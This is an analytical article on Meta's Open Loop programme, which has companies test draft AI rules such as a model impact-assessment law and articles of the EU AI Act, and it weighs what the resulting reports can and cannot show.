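# Open Loop: Meta's programme for testing AI rules, and what its reports show

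## What Open Loop is and how it tests a rule

Open Loop is a programme in which Meta asks companies to try out or comment on rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Meta then publishes the results with recommendations for lawmakers. The rules have included a model law that the organisers drafted, articles of the European Union's AI Act, and voluntary guidance from American, British and Singaporean agencies.

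Meta founded Open Loop when the company was still called Facebook, and it funds and runs the programme. Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021) announced it on 11 January 2021 as a consortium of policymakers and technology companies that would test laws "before they are enacted". The name refers to a feedback loop between policymakers and the people who have to carry out their policies. Two trials had begun before the announcement. One started with Singapore's regulators in April 2020. The other ran in Europe that autumn, and its report came out on the day of the launch.

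Meta's policy staff wrote the early reports. Norberto Andrade, who signed the launch post as global policy lead for digital and AI ethics, is an author of the first three. *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) lists Andrade as director of AI policy and Zarra as AI policy programme manager. In Britain, Meta designed the programme and ran it with the consultancy Accenture, according to Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025).

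Open Loop's partners vary from place to place. The consulting firm Considerati co-designed the first European trial and supported the work on the AI Act, and Accenture joined for the United States and Britain. Governments are closely involved in some programmes and hardly at all in others. Two Singaporean regulators, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Personal Data Protection Commission, were partners in the test of Singapore's own framework. Two Estonian ministries and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority were partners in the AI Act programme. The first European trial had no government partner, though politicians and officials came to its workshops. The British programme was about a set of principles from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but none of the 16 outside experts whom Open Loop thanks came from the CMA; they came from think tanks, trade bodies, universities,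 a law firm and the OECD.

Most companies in the European tests were startups or small firms, while the American and British groups also included multinationals. Academics and civil society groups take part as experts or observers. For example, the advocacy group LGBT Tech belonged to the American expert group (Ithier, 2024, *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program*).

### Policy prototyping

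Designers often build a rough version of a product, watch people use it, and change it before paying for the full version. Policy prototyping applies the same method to law. The organisers give a draft or model rule, called the policy prototype, to people who would have to follow it, ask them to work with it for a few weeks, and record where they get stuck.

Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, base their case for the method on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who saw law as the activity of bringing people's conduct under rules. If a rule is a means to an end, one can ask whether it works, but legislatures rarely test a rule before enacting it. They argue that a bad law can lead to compliance costs, lost opportunities, infringements of rights and unintended side effects. They expect the method to be most useful where technology changes faster than legislation.

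Their own trial is the clearest example. The prototype was a model law, with recitals and articles, that would require companies to assess and reduce the risks of their automated decision systems. The idea came from Facebook's reply to a European Commission white paper. Companies read the law in the first week, simulated compliance with it on one of their own products in the second, and looked back on the exercise in the third. They received a "playbook", a step-by-step guide with lists of harms and remedies, only in the fourth week, so the organisers could see what it added to the legal text. The organisers chose this subject partly for safety, because the model law made demands only on the companies taking part and the trial could not hurt a patient or a customer.

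In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's guidance and often under relaxed rules. A policy experiment instead tests new rules for a limited time in a controlled setting. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024) draws this distinction and gives as one example of a policy experiment a Los Angeles pilot that paid 3,200 residents $1,000 a month for a year. Open Loop shares the aim of such experiments, but its intervention is much weaker because companies only rehearse compliance with a text that nobody enforces against them during the test, whereas the Los Angeles residents received the money.

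### The steps and the three questions

In Open Loop's *How we work*, the method page on the programme's site, the team announces four main steps and then sets out five.

The team starts by analysing the problem. It draws up a theory of change, an account of how a rule is supposed to produce the result its makers want. It records the stage the policy has reached, the regulator's goal (such as more innovation or stronger rights for users), and the requirements that look unclear, technically unfeasible or costly. Because the team picks out these requirements before the test begins, complaints about them are weak evidence about the rest of a law.

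The team then assembles its consortium. Ideally, policymakers vet the outcomes, academics supply expertise, civil society organisations represent consumers and citizens, and companies test the prototype on their real applications. The people an AI system would affect are therefore represented, but they do not take part in the test itself.

In the third step the partners write the prototype, starting from a bill, a framework or an industry guideline. They add a playbook and a "test framework", a working document for judging whether the prototype meets the programme's goals. Participants then try the prototype and the playbook, and the team looks at how clear the text is, how well it meets its goals, what it costs to comply with and enforce, how it affects different groups, and what unintended consequences it may have.

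Finally, the team writes a report with recommendations. The description of this step mentions improving drafts of the "AI RMF", an American framework for managing AI risk, so the page probably dates from the US programme of 2023 and 2024. Facebook's launch post gave a different sequence: create a prototype, test it, revise it based on the results, and make recommendations. The newer list has no separate round of revision, so a programme can complete every step without anyone finding out whether a second draft works better than the first.

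The reports usually reduce the five points to three questions: is the rule clear, is it feasible, and does it reach its goal? The wording varies. Andrade and Kontschieder asked about understanding, effectiveness and costs. In *AI Transparency & Explainability*, on the Singapore trial, Andrade (2022) asked about clarity, effectiveness and "actionability", meaning whether a reader could readily act on the text. By 2025, the criteria in the British report were whether a rule was understandable, feasible in practice and likely to achieve the intended outcome.

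The move from costs to feasibility matters because feasibility is a narrower criterion. In 2021, "costs" included harm to innovation and human rights as well as the expense of compliance. Andrade and Kontschieder also wanted to know who bore the costs, and they would count a policy as a success only if its goal justified them. Feasibility concerns only whether companies can do what the text requires.

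Clarity is the easiest of the three to test, because an exercise can have a right answer. In the AI Act programme, participants were given a scenario in which a company puts a machine learning model on the market and a hospital uses it. They had to work out which was the "provider" and which the "user" under the draft's definitions (Andrade and Zarra, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2022). Tests of feasibility depend more on what companies believe they can do.

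Effectiveness is the hardest quality of a rule to test. In the first European trial, the team judged the model law by whether companies could identify risks, grade them, find measures against them and assess what risk remained. These are steps in a procedure, and a four-week simulation could not show whether fewer people would come to harm. For the AI Act, Andrade and Zarra first had to hypothesise what the legislator wanted each article to achieve, so their verdicts on effectiveness depend on their reading of the law's purpose as well as on the participants' answers.

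### Three kinds of evidence

The most informative programmes have companies apply the text being tested to their own product or practice. In the Singapore trial, participants chose an audience and a purpose for an explanation of one of their AI systems, built the explanation, and designed an interface for it. The organisers followed their work through "missions", which were short tasks, questions, videos and interviews, mostly conducted through an app. This kind of trial can show where a text fails in practice and which steps people skip, but it cannot show how a firm would behave if a regulator were enforcing the text or whether the public would be better off.

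Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledge that their trial fell well short of real compliance. Ten companies took part, two of them for the first week only, and all were startups or young firms in a growth phase. The whole project lasted six weeks, while a thorough risk assessment can take from three months to more than a year. Nobody enforced the model law, and Andrade and Kontschieder suggest that regulators join later trials to test enforcement.

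Open Loop also asks companies questions about a rule without having them carry it out. For the AI Act, 62 people from 53 companies spent three weeks on a closed online forum, answering multiple-choice and open questions about selected articles. Most joined by personal invitation. In return, Meta offered talks with its AI researchers and, for selected companies that went on to the next phase, advertising credits on its platforms. Such answers can show whether readers understand a definition and what they expect to find hard, but not whether they could comply in practice. Andrade and Zarra themselves warn of bias, since the Act would probably apply to these same companies, and add that participants may over- or underestimate their ability to comply.

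The British programme mostly belongs here too. It relied on interviews, surveys and workshops with 14 organisations. Fewer than half of them had known of the CMA's principles, and the others could hardly show how they applied them in practice.

Open Loop also holds workshops. From June to September 2025 it brought together more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, developers and governance experts in Copenhagen, Brussels, Munich, Paris, Warsaw and The Hague. They discussed how to simplify EU digital law, especially where the AI Act meets the rules on data protection and electronic privacy. The sessions followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Open Loop planned a worldwide series on open source AI under the same rule. A workshop can show which complaints and remedies circulate among the people invited, but not how common or well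 founded they are. The European sessions also had no prototype to try, so they stretch the term "policy prototyping" well beyond its original sense.

Brennen and Perault think incomplete information is better than none, although they concede that even a proper pilot gives limited insight into what a policy does at scale. But governments would run the trials they propose, and companies would have to share data on compliance costs and product performance. Open Loop asked for no proprietary or sensitive information in its European tests. That probably made it easier to recruit companies, and it leaves outsiders with little to check the companies' answers against.

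### The programmes since 2020

Meta and its partners wrote some of the texts themselves. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* describes a framework they developed in Mexico for explaining AI decisions, and its *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* describes one they developed in India for consulting the people affected by an AI system. The American programme used official guidance. According to Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management*, companies worked with the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and later with NIST's draft "profile" for generative AI.

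| Place | Date | Rule or text | Participants | Main partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Asia-Pacific | April 2020 – March 2021 | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and its self-assessment guide | 12 organisations, Meta among them | Singapore's media development and data protection regulators |
| Europe | September – November 2020 | Model law on automated decision impact assessment | 10 companies | Considerati |
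| Mexico | February – August 2021 | Framework and playbook on AI transparency and explainability | 10 companies | C Minds, Inter-American Development Bank; support from the national data protection institute |
| EU | June – July 2022 (first part) | Articles of the draft AI Act | 62 people from 53 companies | Estonian ministries, Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
| Brazil and Uruguay | September 2022 – April 2023 | Prototype guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies | — | — |
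| India | January – August 2023 | Framework for stakeholder engagement | 12 companies | ArtEZ University of the Arts, The Dialogue |
| United States | From November 2023; second report November 2024 | NIST risk framework and generative AI profile | 40 companies in the first phase | Accenture |
| United Kingdom | From September 2024; report February 2025 | CMA principles on AI foundation models | 14 organisations | Accenture |
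| EU (workshops) | June – September 2025 | No single text; AI Act and data protection law | More than 120 experts | — |
| India | From July 2025, for six months | Data protection act and draft rules | More than 50 companies | — |

Open Loop's homepage dates the launch of its AI Act programme to September 2020, which cannot be right, because the European Commission published the first draft of the Act in April 2021. The programme continued after the forum of summer 2022, and Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act* counts five reports from it, the last from June 2023. Open Loop also ran twin programmes in Brazil and Uruguay on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a firm use data while exposing less about the people in it. Its summaries of the two programmes don't give the number of participants or name a partner.

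The second Indian programme deals with anonymisation, which means removing from data anything that could identify a person. Open Loop wanted to explore what practical guidance on anonymisation might look like under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its draft rules, particularly for companies that build generative AI. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the Indian government issued the final rules on 13 November 2025. Open Loop's report was not due until early 2026, so its findings could still inform later guidance, but not the draft rules the companies were working from.

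In April 2026 the programme's page still listed that report as due in "early 2026", and it seems not to have appeared since. Open Loop's latest publication with a firm date is the report on the EU workshops. It came out after the European Commission released its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. It is uncertain whether Open Loop is still active in December 2026.

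## Trials in which companies tried out a rule or guideline

### The European trial of a risk-assessment law

The model law in the first European trial, which Andrade and Kontschieder print in full, would have required an Automated Decision Impact Assessment, or ADIA. Under Article 4, the core of the law, an organisation must consider the risks to people's rights and freedoms before it deploys an automated decision system. If the risk is likely to be high, it must write an assessment containing a description of the system, a check on the training data, an account of the risks to the people affected, and the measures against those risks. If it can't or won't reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before deploying the system.

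The clearest example is Feedzai, which sells software to fight financial crime. Its system estimates whether a bank account application is fraudulent, and banks use the estimate when deciding whether to open the account. Feedzai's staff first considered false positives, the honest applicants whom the system flags as fraudsters. If the system wrongly flags people of a certain age, income or postcode more often, those people lose access to banking more often than others. The staff also saw a problem outside the data. People without bank accounts can't get credit, so they can't show that they are creditworthy. The staff also identified a privacy risk, because applications contain details of identity, address, job and income.

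Feedzai described four measures against unfair refusals. It weighs fairness against accuracy when it chooses a model, monitors the models in use for anomalies, audits them for bias every month, and has data scientists and fraud analysts check the reasons behind a sample of predictions. At least some of these measures were already in place, so the assessment partly recorded existing practice. The last step, judging whether the measures were good enough, went less well. Feedzai's staff worried that the lack of guidance on how to judge this left companies too much discretion. Andrade and Kontschieder give no rates of wrongful refusal.

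The case also shows a problem with assigning the duty to assess by role. Feedzai called itself the "developer" and the bank the "user", but Article 4 puts that duty on the user. Under a real law of this kind, the bank would have had to do the assessment, probably with information that only Feedzai had. Allegro.ai, which provides a platform for building machine learning systems, fitted neither role and assessed an imaginary customer's product instead.

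All the companies could name some risks. Most named what Andrade and Kontschieder call functional risks, such as biased data or a model that performs badly. Far fewer saw structural risks, which come from the use of a system in society, such as people relying on it too much. Most companies found the text of the law clear, but only half were confident that they could comply. They disagreed about what "large scale" meant. One counted the words processed, while another counted the people in front of a camera. One company pointed out that it could not fully judge whether its data were representative until the system was in use, although the law required the assessment beforehand.

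The playbook helped companies notice structural risks. Evo, which automates pricing and supply decisions for retailers, noticed only after reading it that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice. RiAtlas, which monitors patients' health, realised that insurers could use its results to set the terms of individual policies. All participants said they would change their assessments. The companies also reported which of the playbook's ten steps they had taken before using it. All had described their system and considered its impact on stakeholders, but only 60% had estimated the probability of harm and 40% had assessed the consequences of their countermeasures. These percentages are either rounded or based on fewer than eight companies, since two of the ten had left after the first week and 60% of eight is not a whole number.

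The trial's most useful result was probably the discovery of a drafting fault in Article 4. The organisers wanted companies to grade each risk and to judge what risk remained after countermeasures, but the article did not explicitly require either, and most companies did neither. Andrade and Kontschieder then proposed a new Article 4 requiring companies to determine how significant the risks are and to explain why their measures are adequate. The trial ended without a test of the new wording.

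The most common estimate for a full assessment was between 5 and 50 hours. Every company would involve both lawyers and engineers, and some would hire outside counsel. Andrade and Kontschieder saw no sign that the work would overburden companies, especially those that already assess data protection risks under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. But the companies had only simulated an assessment, and their estimates exclude the work of fixing any problems it finds.

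### Procedure or a fixed list

Andrade and Kontschieder mainly recommend that lawmakers prescribe a procedure for identifying high-risk systems instead of a fixed list. The European Commission's 2020 white paper had proposed treating a system as high-risk if it belonged to a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its use was also likely to create significant risks. Andrade and Kontschieder object that risk depends on context and that AI systems change after release, so a list drawn up in advance will miss new dangers and burden harmless products. They also recommend that the assessed risk determine which further duties apply, such as providing human oversight or a right of redress.

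These arguments are reasonable, but they don't come from the trial, in which no company worked with a fixed list that could be compared with the procedure. Some of the findings favour a list. A company that overlooks structural risks may conclude in good faith that its system is not high-risk and stop there, whereas if the legislature has listed that use, the company doesn't make the decision. Andrade and Kontschieder themselves urge lawmakers to define the relevant risks as narrowly and clearly as possible, because a law that depends on "moral imagination" gives companies too little certainty. One can combine the two positions by attaching a catalogue of harms to the procedure, as the playbook did, but then much of the assessment depends on the catalogue.

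They also recommend publishing guidance together with a law, clarifying the roles of the different companies, and merging the new assessment with the one under the GDPR. These proposals follow more directly from the participants' difficulties. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, a web summary of the trial, is more positive than the full report and presents the assessments as proven effective. Andrade and Kontschieder call the trial a success overall but write that the law on its own was "only partly successful".

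### Explaining AI decisions in Singapore and Mexico

The Singapore trial used passages on explaining AI decisions from the Model AI Governance Framework and its self-assessment guide. According to Andrade, each company had to plan two explanations and choose a technique for generating them from its model. For each explanation, the company had to specify the content, audience, purpose and circumstances.

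Halosis makes an automated assistant for people who sell goods on social media. Its design marked the assistant with a robot icon and let sellers choose whether to use the assistant or answer customers themselves. Nodeflux, a facial recognition company, demonstrated a feature that would explain false matches to customers.

According to the chapter on the final phase, time and resources ran short, so selected companies presented drafts and mock-ups at a closing workshop instead of testing the explanations with people from the intended audience. In the executive summary, however, Andrade writes that this testing was part of the final phase. The trial therefore shows that companies could design explanations, but not that anyone outside the programme understood them.

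Participants found the guidance clear, and it drew their attention to questions they had not considered, but they doubted they could act on it. They wanted advice tied to the stages of building a system, such as training and testing, and benchmarks for telling whether an explanation was good enough. They had mentors, a software platform and a technical handbook to help them, so a company working alone would probably find the guidance even harder to act on.

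The companies described four trade-offs:

- **Security.** A detailed explanation may help people game a system. Some participants doubted this, since an ordinary user needs much less detail than an attacker.
- **Accuracy.** Simple models are easier to explain but, according to one participant, perform less well. Andrade notes that researchers dispute this and that some recommend inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.
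- **Trade secrets.** Full disclosure could reveal source code or other proprietary information. Nodeflux, Bukalapak and Deloitte thought explainability should come first where a system can seriously affect people's safety or lives.
- **Understanding.** Too much detail can confuse people or make them more suspicious. Bukalapak suggested starting with a simple explanation and letting people ask for more.

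Companies formed these views while working on real products, but Andrade does not report how much accuracy any of them gave up or whether anyone gamed a system.

One participant called the effort and cost of adding explanations "unclear and uncertain", and Andrade recommends developing methods to estimate them. Companies had to work on the trial for about half a year during the pandemic, and their commitment rose and fell. Andrade concludes that two explanations per company were too many and that the organisers had underestimated the technical work.

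The Mexican trial covered the same subject with ten companies and a framework written for the trial. In its summary, Open Loop recommends that companies briefly explain how a system reaches decisions and processes data, and build these explanations into the notifications and screens people already see. It also recommends making sure that the benefits of transparency outweigh its costs. The summary gives no figures for either, so a regulator could not use it to decide when the benefits are greater.

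### India, Brazil and Uruguay

In the first Indian trial, 12 companies gave feedback on a framework for consulting the people whom an AI system affects. The organisers also used desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops. Open Loop recommends that guidance on such consultation cover the whole life of a system and stay voluntary, and that government set an example in its own AI projects. The trial seems unable to support the preference for voluntary guidance, because nobody tested a binding version.

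The twin programmes in Brazil and Uruguay aimed to help companies choose and use privacy-enhancing technologies to remove identifying details from data. The prototype included a playbook. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping* briefly describes both programmes' aims but gives no results.

### The US programme

The American programme was larger, but it provides less direct evidence of how guidance works in use. From January to April 2024, 40 companies took part in a first phase on two topics from NIST's work on generative AI. These were red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and reducing the risks of synthetic content, which is AI-generated text, images, sound or video. Open Loop wanted to learn about companies' current practices and their opinion of NIST's framework, and promised participants discussions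 and workshops. Companies' descriptions of how they already red-team their models are useful, but they do not test whether the framework improves red-teaming.

The November 2024 report is about NIST's draft Generative AI Profile. Open Loop says the companies had "analyzed and started to operationalize" the draft, which could mean anything from a close reading to a new testing procedure. They wanted NIST to define the roles and responsibilities of companies along the AI value chain, and they wanted international standards to leave room for decisions based on context. There is some reason to take the first request seriously, because companies in the European trial ran into confusion over "developer" and "user" while doing an assessment. The wish for flexibility is a preference, and Open Loop's account doesn't show that a stricter standard would work worse.

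### What small volunteer trials can show

A handful of companies is often enough to find faults in a text. If several competent readers can't tell which role they have under a law, its drafters have a problem. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) also worked with a small group, 14 practitioners and six compliance experts, in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*. Other research supports some of Open Loop's findings. Altiorem's *AI governance behind the scenes*, a summary of research with more than 60 companies, also mentions that it is difficult to judge whether countermeasures work.

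The trials do not establish how common a problem is or what a typical company would do, because the participants were volunteers. More than half of those in the European trial had experience with risk assessments. In Singapore, most came through an accelerator run by Meta and the regulator, and Meta itself was one of the 12 participants. Companies with little interest in responsible AI were unlikely to join, though they might be the ones a rule most needs to influence.

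The trials also had no comparison groups. In Europe, every company read the law first and the playbook later, so companies may have found some of the new risks because they had two more weeks to think. The organisers could have given half of the companies the playbook at the start, but this would have shown only whether it helps companies list more risks. Testing whether a rule reduces harm would require measuring outcomes, such as wrongful refusals of bank accounts, at companies that follow the rule and at similar ones that don't.

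The companies also had to imagine harm to other people, since no bank applicants or patients took part. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a page from the research institute Data & Society, warns that impact assessments risk being superficial unless they are grounded in relationships and built with affected communities. The companies struggled with structural risks, which fits that warning, though the trial can't show that outside participation would have solved the problem.

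### Whether regulators changed their guidance

There is no good evidence that any of these trials led a regulator to change its text. Three months after the European report, the Commission proposed an AI Act with a list of high-risk uses, contrary to the report's main recommendation. In the United States, Open Loop claims only that its results can inform later versions of NIST's framework. NIST published the final Generative AI Profile in July 2024, before Open Loop's November report on the draft, although companies may have passed on comments earlier.

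Singapore is the most plausible case of a trial influencing policy. Andrade writes that the trial helped inform the regulators' ongoing work on AI governance, and a senior official of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) praised it in a foreword. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) credits feedback from companies for the second edition of the Model Framework, but that edition came out in January 2020, three months before the trial began. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the 2020 versions of the framework and the self-assessment guide, so the regulators do not seem to have replaced the texts the companies tested.

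Singapore may have used lessons from the trial in AI Verify, a toolkit it launched in 2022 for testing AI systems against governance principles. IMDA names Meta among the companies it consulted on the toolkit, which is the kind of thing participants had wanted: something more practical than principles. But AI Singapore, a national programme that mentored the companies in the trial, was also calling for software tools and standardised tests, and Andrade does not identify any part of AI Verify that came from the trial.

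## The test of the draft EU AI Act

The programme on the EU AI Act was Open Loop's largest test of a rule up to that point. The European Commission's April 2021 draft placed its strictest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or law enforcement. In an online forum in June and July 2022, Andrade and Zarra asked companies whether they understood selected articles on those duties and thought they could comply. The companies answered questions and discussed invented scenarios but did not carry out the duties.

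Of the 53 companies, 42 had fewer than 50 employees and only four had more than 250. About half of the 62 participants had little or no experience with digital regulation. The group also included law firms and several sellers of AI governance tools, such as Credo AI and Enzai, whose customers need help with this kind of law. The number of respondents ranged from 36 on human oversight to 53 on data quality.

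Andrade and Zarra conclude that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible, but this overall finding is not very informative because the results differ so much from article to article.

### Who is responsible for a system

The draft gave most duties to the "provider", the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "user" was an organisation that used a system under its own authority. Of 49 respondents, 23 called themselves providers only and one called itself a user only. Andrade and Zarra see this as a sign that the definitions are clear. However, they had recruited AI developers, and they did not check whether respondents had chosen the right role. Similarly, 77% of 48 respondents agreed that they could describe their system's "intended purpose", but nobody had to write the description.

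Of 48 respondents, 45% disagreed that there is always a clear distinction between a user and a provider. Knowing of one exception was enough reason to disagree, so the comments are more useful than the percentage. LearnerShape, an education company, seemed to be both a user and a provider because it relied on models that others had developed. Other participants pointed out that customers often set a system's requirements or supply its training data.

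In the hospital scenario, most participants correctly identified the company that sold the model as the provider and the hospital as the user. SynerScope added that the roles become less clear if the hospital builds the model into a system of its own. Article 28 of the draft already covered some such cases, since a user that substantially modified a high-risk system became its provider. Andrade and Zarra do not list that article among those they tested, so some of the confusion may have arisen because companies saw the definitions without it.

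In the second scenario, Aladin, a multinational online retailer, hires a consulting firm, Baloo, to build a model that selects the best job applicants. Baloo trains the model with Pocahontas, an open-source machine learning framework from Goofy, a "social technology company". The training data come from Simba, a marketing company. The model turns out to be biased against women, most likely because the data were not representative, and the question is who is liable.

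Participants named Aladin most often, because it had commissioned the system and used it on applicants. AUNOA, a Spanish company, objected that a customer can't know everything about the models and data it pays for. Baloo came second, because participants thought a developer should check its training data and test the model for bias before handing it over. They saw receiving biased data as at most a mitigating circumstance. Some also blamed Simba for supplying the data. Andrade and Zarra don't say how many people gave each answer.

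Few participants blamed Goofy, probably because the scenario names the data as the likely cause and mentions no fault in Pocahontas. Enzai asked what would happen if Goofy knew of a dangerous flaw and told nobody. That case would have better tested what open-source suppliers owe the companies that use their software. Goofy also resembles Meta, which developed the open-source framework PyTorch, so the organisers had an interest in the answer.

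The scenario also treats safety duties and liability as one question. The Act sets out what companies must do to make a system safe, while contracts and other laws mostly determine who pays for damage. Travers Smith, a law firm, asked whether a regulator should overrule a contract between businesses. Aladin may also have been a provider as well as the "user", which is what Andrade and Zarra call it. It had a system developed, and if it put that system into service under its own name, it fitted the draft's definition of a provider.

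### Risks, data and documentation

Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks and to evaluate those that might arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Most of the 45 respondents said they understood "known and foreseeable", but a substantial number had little or no idea what it meant. Credo AI asked who the risks should be known to, since a regulator, a data scientist and a sociologist would each notice different ones. Most respondents were only "somewhat confident" that they could foresee risks and misuse.

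A majority also said they would assess risks even if the law did not class their system as high-risk. This is weak evidence of what they would do, because most of the companies had no dedicated risk management system for AI or were still developing one. One participant doubted that voluntary assessments would be formal or thorough.

When participants gave examples of risks, they mostly named causes, such as biased data or a model whose performance declines over time. They said less about the effects on people, such as exclusion or a damaged reputation. Companies in the 2020 European trial did much the same when they assessed their own products, so this is one of Open Loop's better-supported findings. Andrade and Zarra recommend more guidance on risk assessment, especially for small companies, which rarely have their own specialists.

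Andrade and Zarra are less convincing on misuse. In one scenario, a company called Jupiter sells a face-matching system meant for law enforcement, and its investors and clients start using it on dates and at parties. Most participants thought Jupiter could have foreseen this. Andrade and Zarra object that foreseeing all potential misuse is "a bridge too far", although the draft covered only reasonably foreseeable misuse. The participants' problem was not knowing how hard they had to look for it.

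Another scenario concerned a tool for predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend. Some participants would accept a small remaining bias if the tool did better than human judges, or if people could appeal. Others could not imagine any acceptable risk in a sentencing decision made without human involvement. More precise drafting would not settle this disagreement, which was about what is fair rather than what the article meant.

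The strongest objection was to Article 10, which required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The 53 respondents thought relevance and representativeness the most feasible and clearly rejected the last two. Wayve, which works on self-driving vehicles, pointed out that data complete enough for one use may be unfit for another. Academic critics of the draft also doubted that authorities could enforce the wording. The small sample matters little here, since nobody can prove that a large dataset contains no errors. But Andrade and Zarra go too far in predicting that the requirement would make it "de facto impossible" to provide high-risk AI in Europe, because that would depend on how literally regulators read it, which the forum could not test.

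Participants then commented on a version from the European Parliament, which asked only that data be as free of errors and as complete as possible. This removed the impossible demand but made it harder to know when a company had done enough. Some participants thought it an improvement, while others found it vague. Tgs Baltic, another law firm, warned that an authority could easily declare a dataset not sufficiently free of errors.

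The documentation rules in Article 11 caused a similar problem. Half of 40 respondents did not know how much detail they had to give about the development of their systems. Gossik, a Swiss company, said that developers make too many intuitive assumptions to list them all. Developers who build on another company's pre-trained model often can't describe the training data because they have never had access to it.

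The language services company Translated could not see how a request for illustrations of a product's "internal layout" applied to software that produces a score. The request probably didn't apply, because the annex asked for such illustrations only where the AI was a component of a product, and only "as applicable". Drafters could prevent this misunderstanding with a sentence of guidance.

Andrade and Zarra blame the draft's "high degree of prescriptiveness", arguing that the more requirements a law lists, the more questions it raises. But the participants asked for templates, metrics and practical guidance, which would add detail. A simpler explanation is that the annex was specific about which topics to cover but vague about how much to write. Andrade and Zarra also warn that the documentation will become a "paper tiger" if regulators lack qualified staff to read it.

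Participants also pointed out that providers had to document a system's limitations before release, even though some appear only when people use it. Andrade and Zarra therefore suggest letting companies test systems in real conditions without formally putting them on the market.

Most of 37 respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could make their systems transparent enough, though they expected trade-offs with performance like those in the Singapore trial. The 36 who answered on human oversight generally expected overseers to need at least average technical skills, while participants wanted everyday operation to require little or none. A doctor may need an explanation of one result, whereas a risk manager needs to know how accurate the system is overall. Andrade and Zarra recommend that the Act distinguish these audiences more clearly.

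Almost all participants in an optional activity on regulatory sandboxes liked the idea and wanted to join one. They asked for collaboration, transparency, legal certainty and protection from enforcement. The sandboxes did not yet exist, and participants could express interest without committing to join.

### The four reports of 2023

Andrade and Zarra made nine recommendations in November 2022, and Andrade and Zarra presented six in Meta's announcement of March 2023. Four more reports followed that year, which Open Loop summarises on the programme's page:

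- **Taxonomy of actors (April).** It proposes an alternative to the draft's list of roles.
- **Sandboxes (April).** It recommends clear goals, technical expertise and transparency.
- **Risk and transparency (June).** It recommends continued monitoring, human oversight and instructions in modules for interpreting a system's output.
- **Notices to users (June).** It recommends notifications designed around the people who receive them, with more information about how an AI system reaches decisions.

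Credo AI's *AI Compliance* counts three of the five reports as part of the programme's work on requirements for AI systems. The report on notices may be the only one based on the views of ordinary people, since the original plan included an EU survey on notices. The summaries give no participant numbers or results, so they don't show how strong the evidence for these later recommendations is.

### How much the adopted Act took from Open Loop

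Open Loop states that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations, on clearer definitions, guidance, duties tailored to risk, and sandboxes. The Commission's original draft already imposed different duties for different levels of risk, and *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a paper from the European Parliament's research service, traces the sandboxes to the same draft. The Parliament had been calling for regulatory sandboxes since 2019.

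A fair test has to compare the details and ask who proposed them first.

| Subject | Draft of 2021 | Recommendation of November 2022 | Act after the 2026 amendments | Earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality (Article 10) | Free of errors and complete | Revise both terms; give guidance and metrics | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" | Parliament's softer version, which participants saw in the forum |
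| Roles (Articles 3 and 25) | Provider, user, importer, distributor | Add roles or explain how companies share the work | "Deployer" replaces "user"; more duties to share information | Amendments from Parliament's legal affairs committee, August 2022 |
| Sandboxes (Article 53, now 57) | Member states may set them up | Create conditions such as legal certainty and protection from enforcement | At least one per member state; no fines under the Act for participants who follow the rules | Parliament amendments, June 2022, on legal certainty and work with regulators |

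The match on data quality is close. The current wording, given on the *Article 10* page of the European Commission's online guide to the law, requires data to be complete only "in view of the intended purpose". The 2026 amendments did not change that sentence. But the Parliament had drafted similar wording before the companies gave their opinion of it, so Open Loop at most supported a change already under way. The Commission's summary on the page still describes the data as "free of errors" without the qualification, though it adds that such summaries are not binding.

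The adopted Act only partly matches Andrade and Zarra's suggestions on roles. Its definition of "deployer", reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, is almost identical to the draft's definition of "user". The new word should help with one problem from the forum, where some participants took "user" to mean the patient. Andrade and Zarra had also suggested defining when two companies become "co-providers", but the Act instead moves the provider role from one company to another, as the draft did. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider if, for example, it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, technical access and information about known limitations, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

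The adopted rules would change parts of the hiring scenario. Under Article 25, whichever company counts as the provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers of models, tools, services and components, setting out the information and help it needs to comply. The article does not mention training data, so it is unclear whether Simba would have to sign one. Goofy would not, because the rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components other than general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 of the Act encourages open-source developers to publish model cards and data sheets, much as Zupervise, one of the participants, had suggested for Goofy.

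The sandbox rules include the protection from enforcement that participants most clearly wanted. Under Article 57(12), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, authorities may not fine a participant for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith, though it remains liable for damage to others. Relaxed enforcement is a common feature of sandboxes, so lawmakers could easily have included it without Open Loop. The proposal for testing in real conditions has a clearer earlier source, as Andrade and Zarra note that the French and Czech presidencies of the Council, which represents the member states, had already put it forward.

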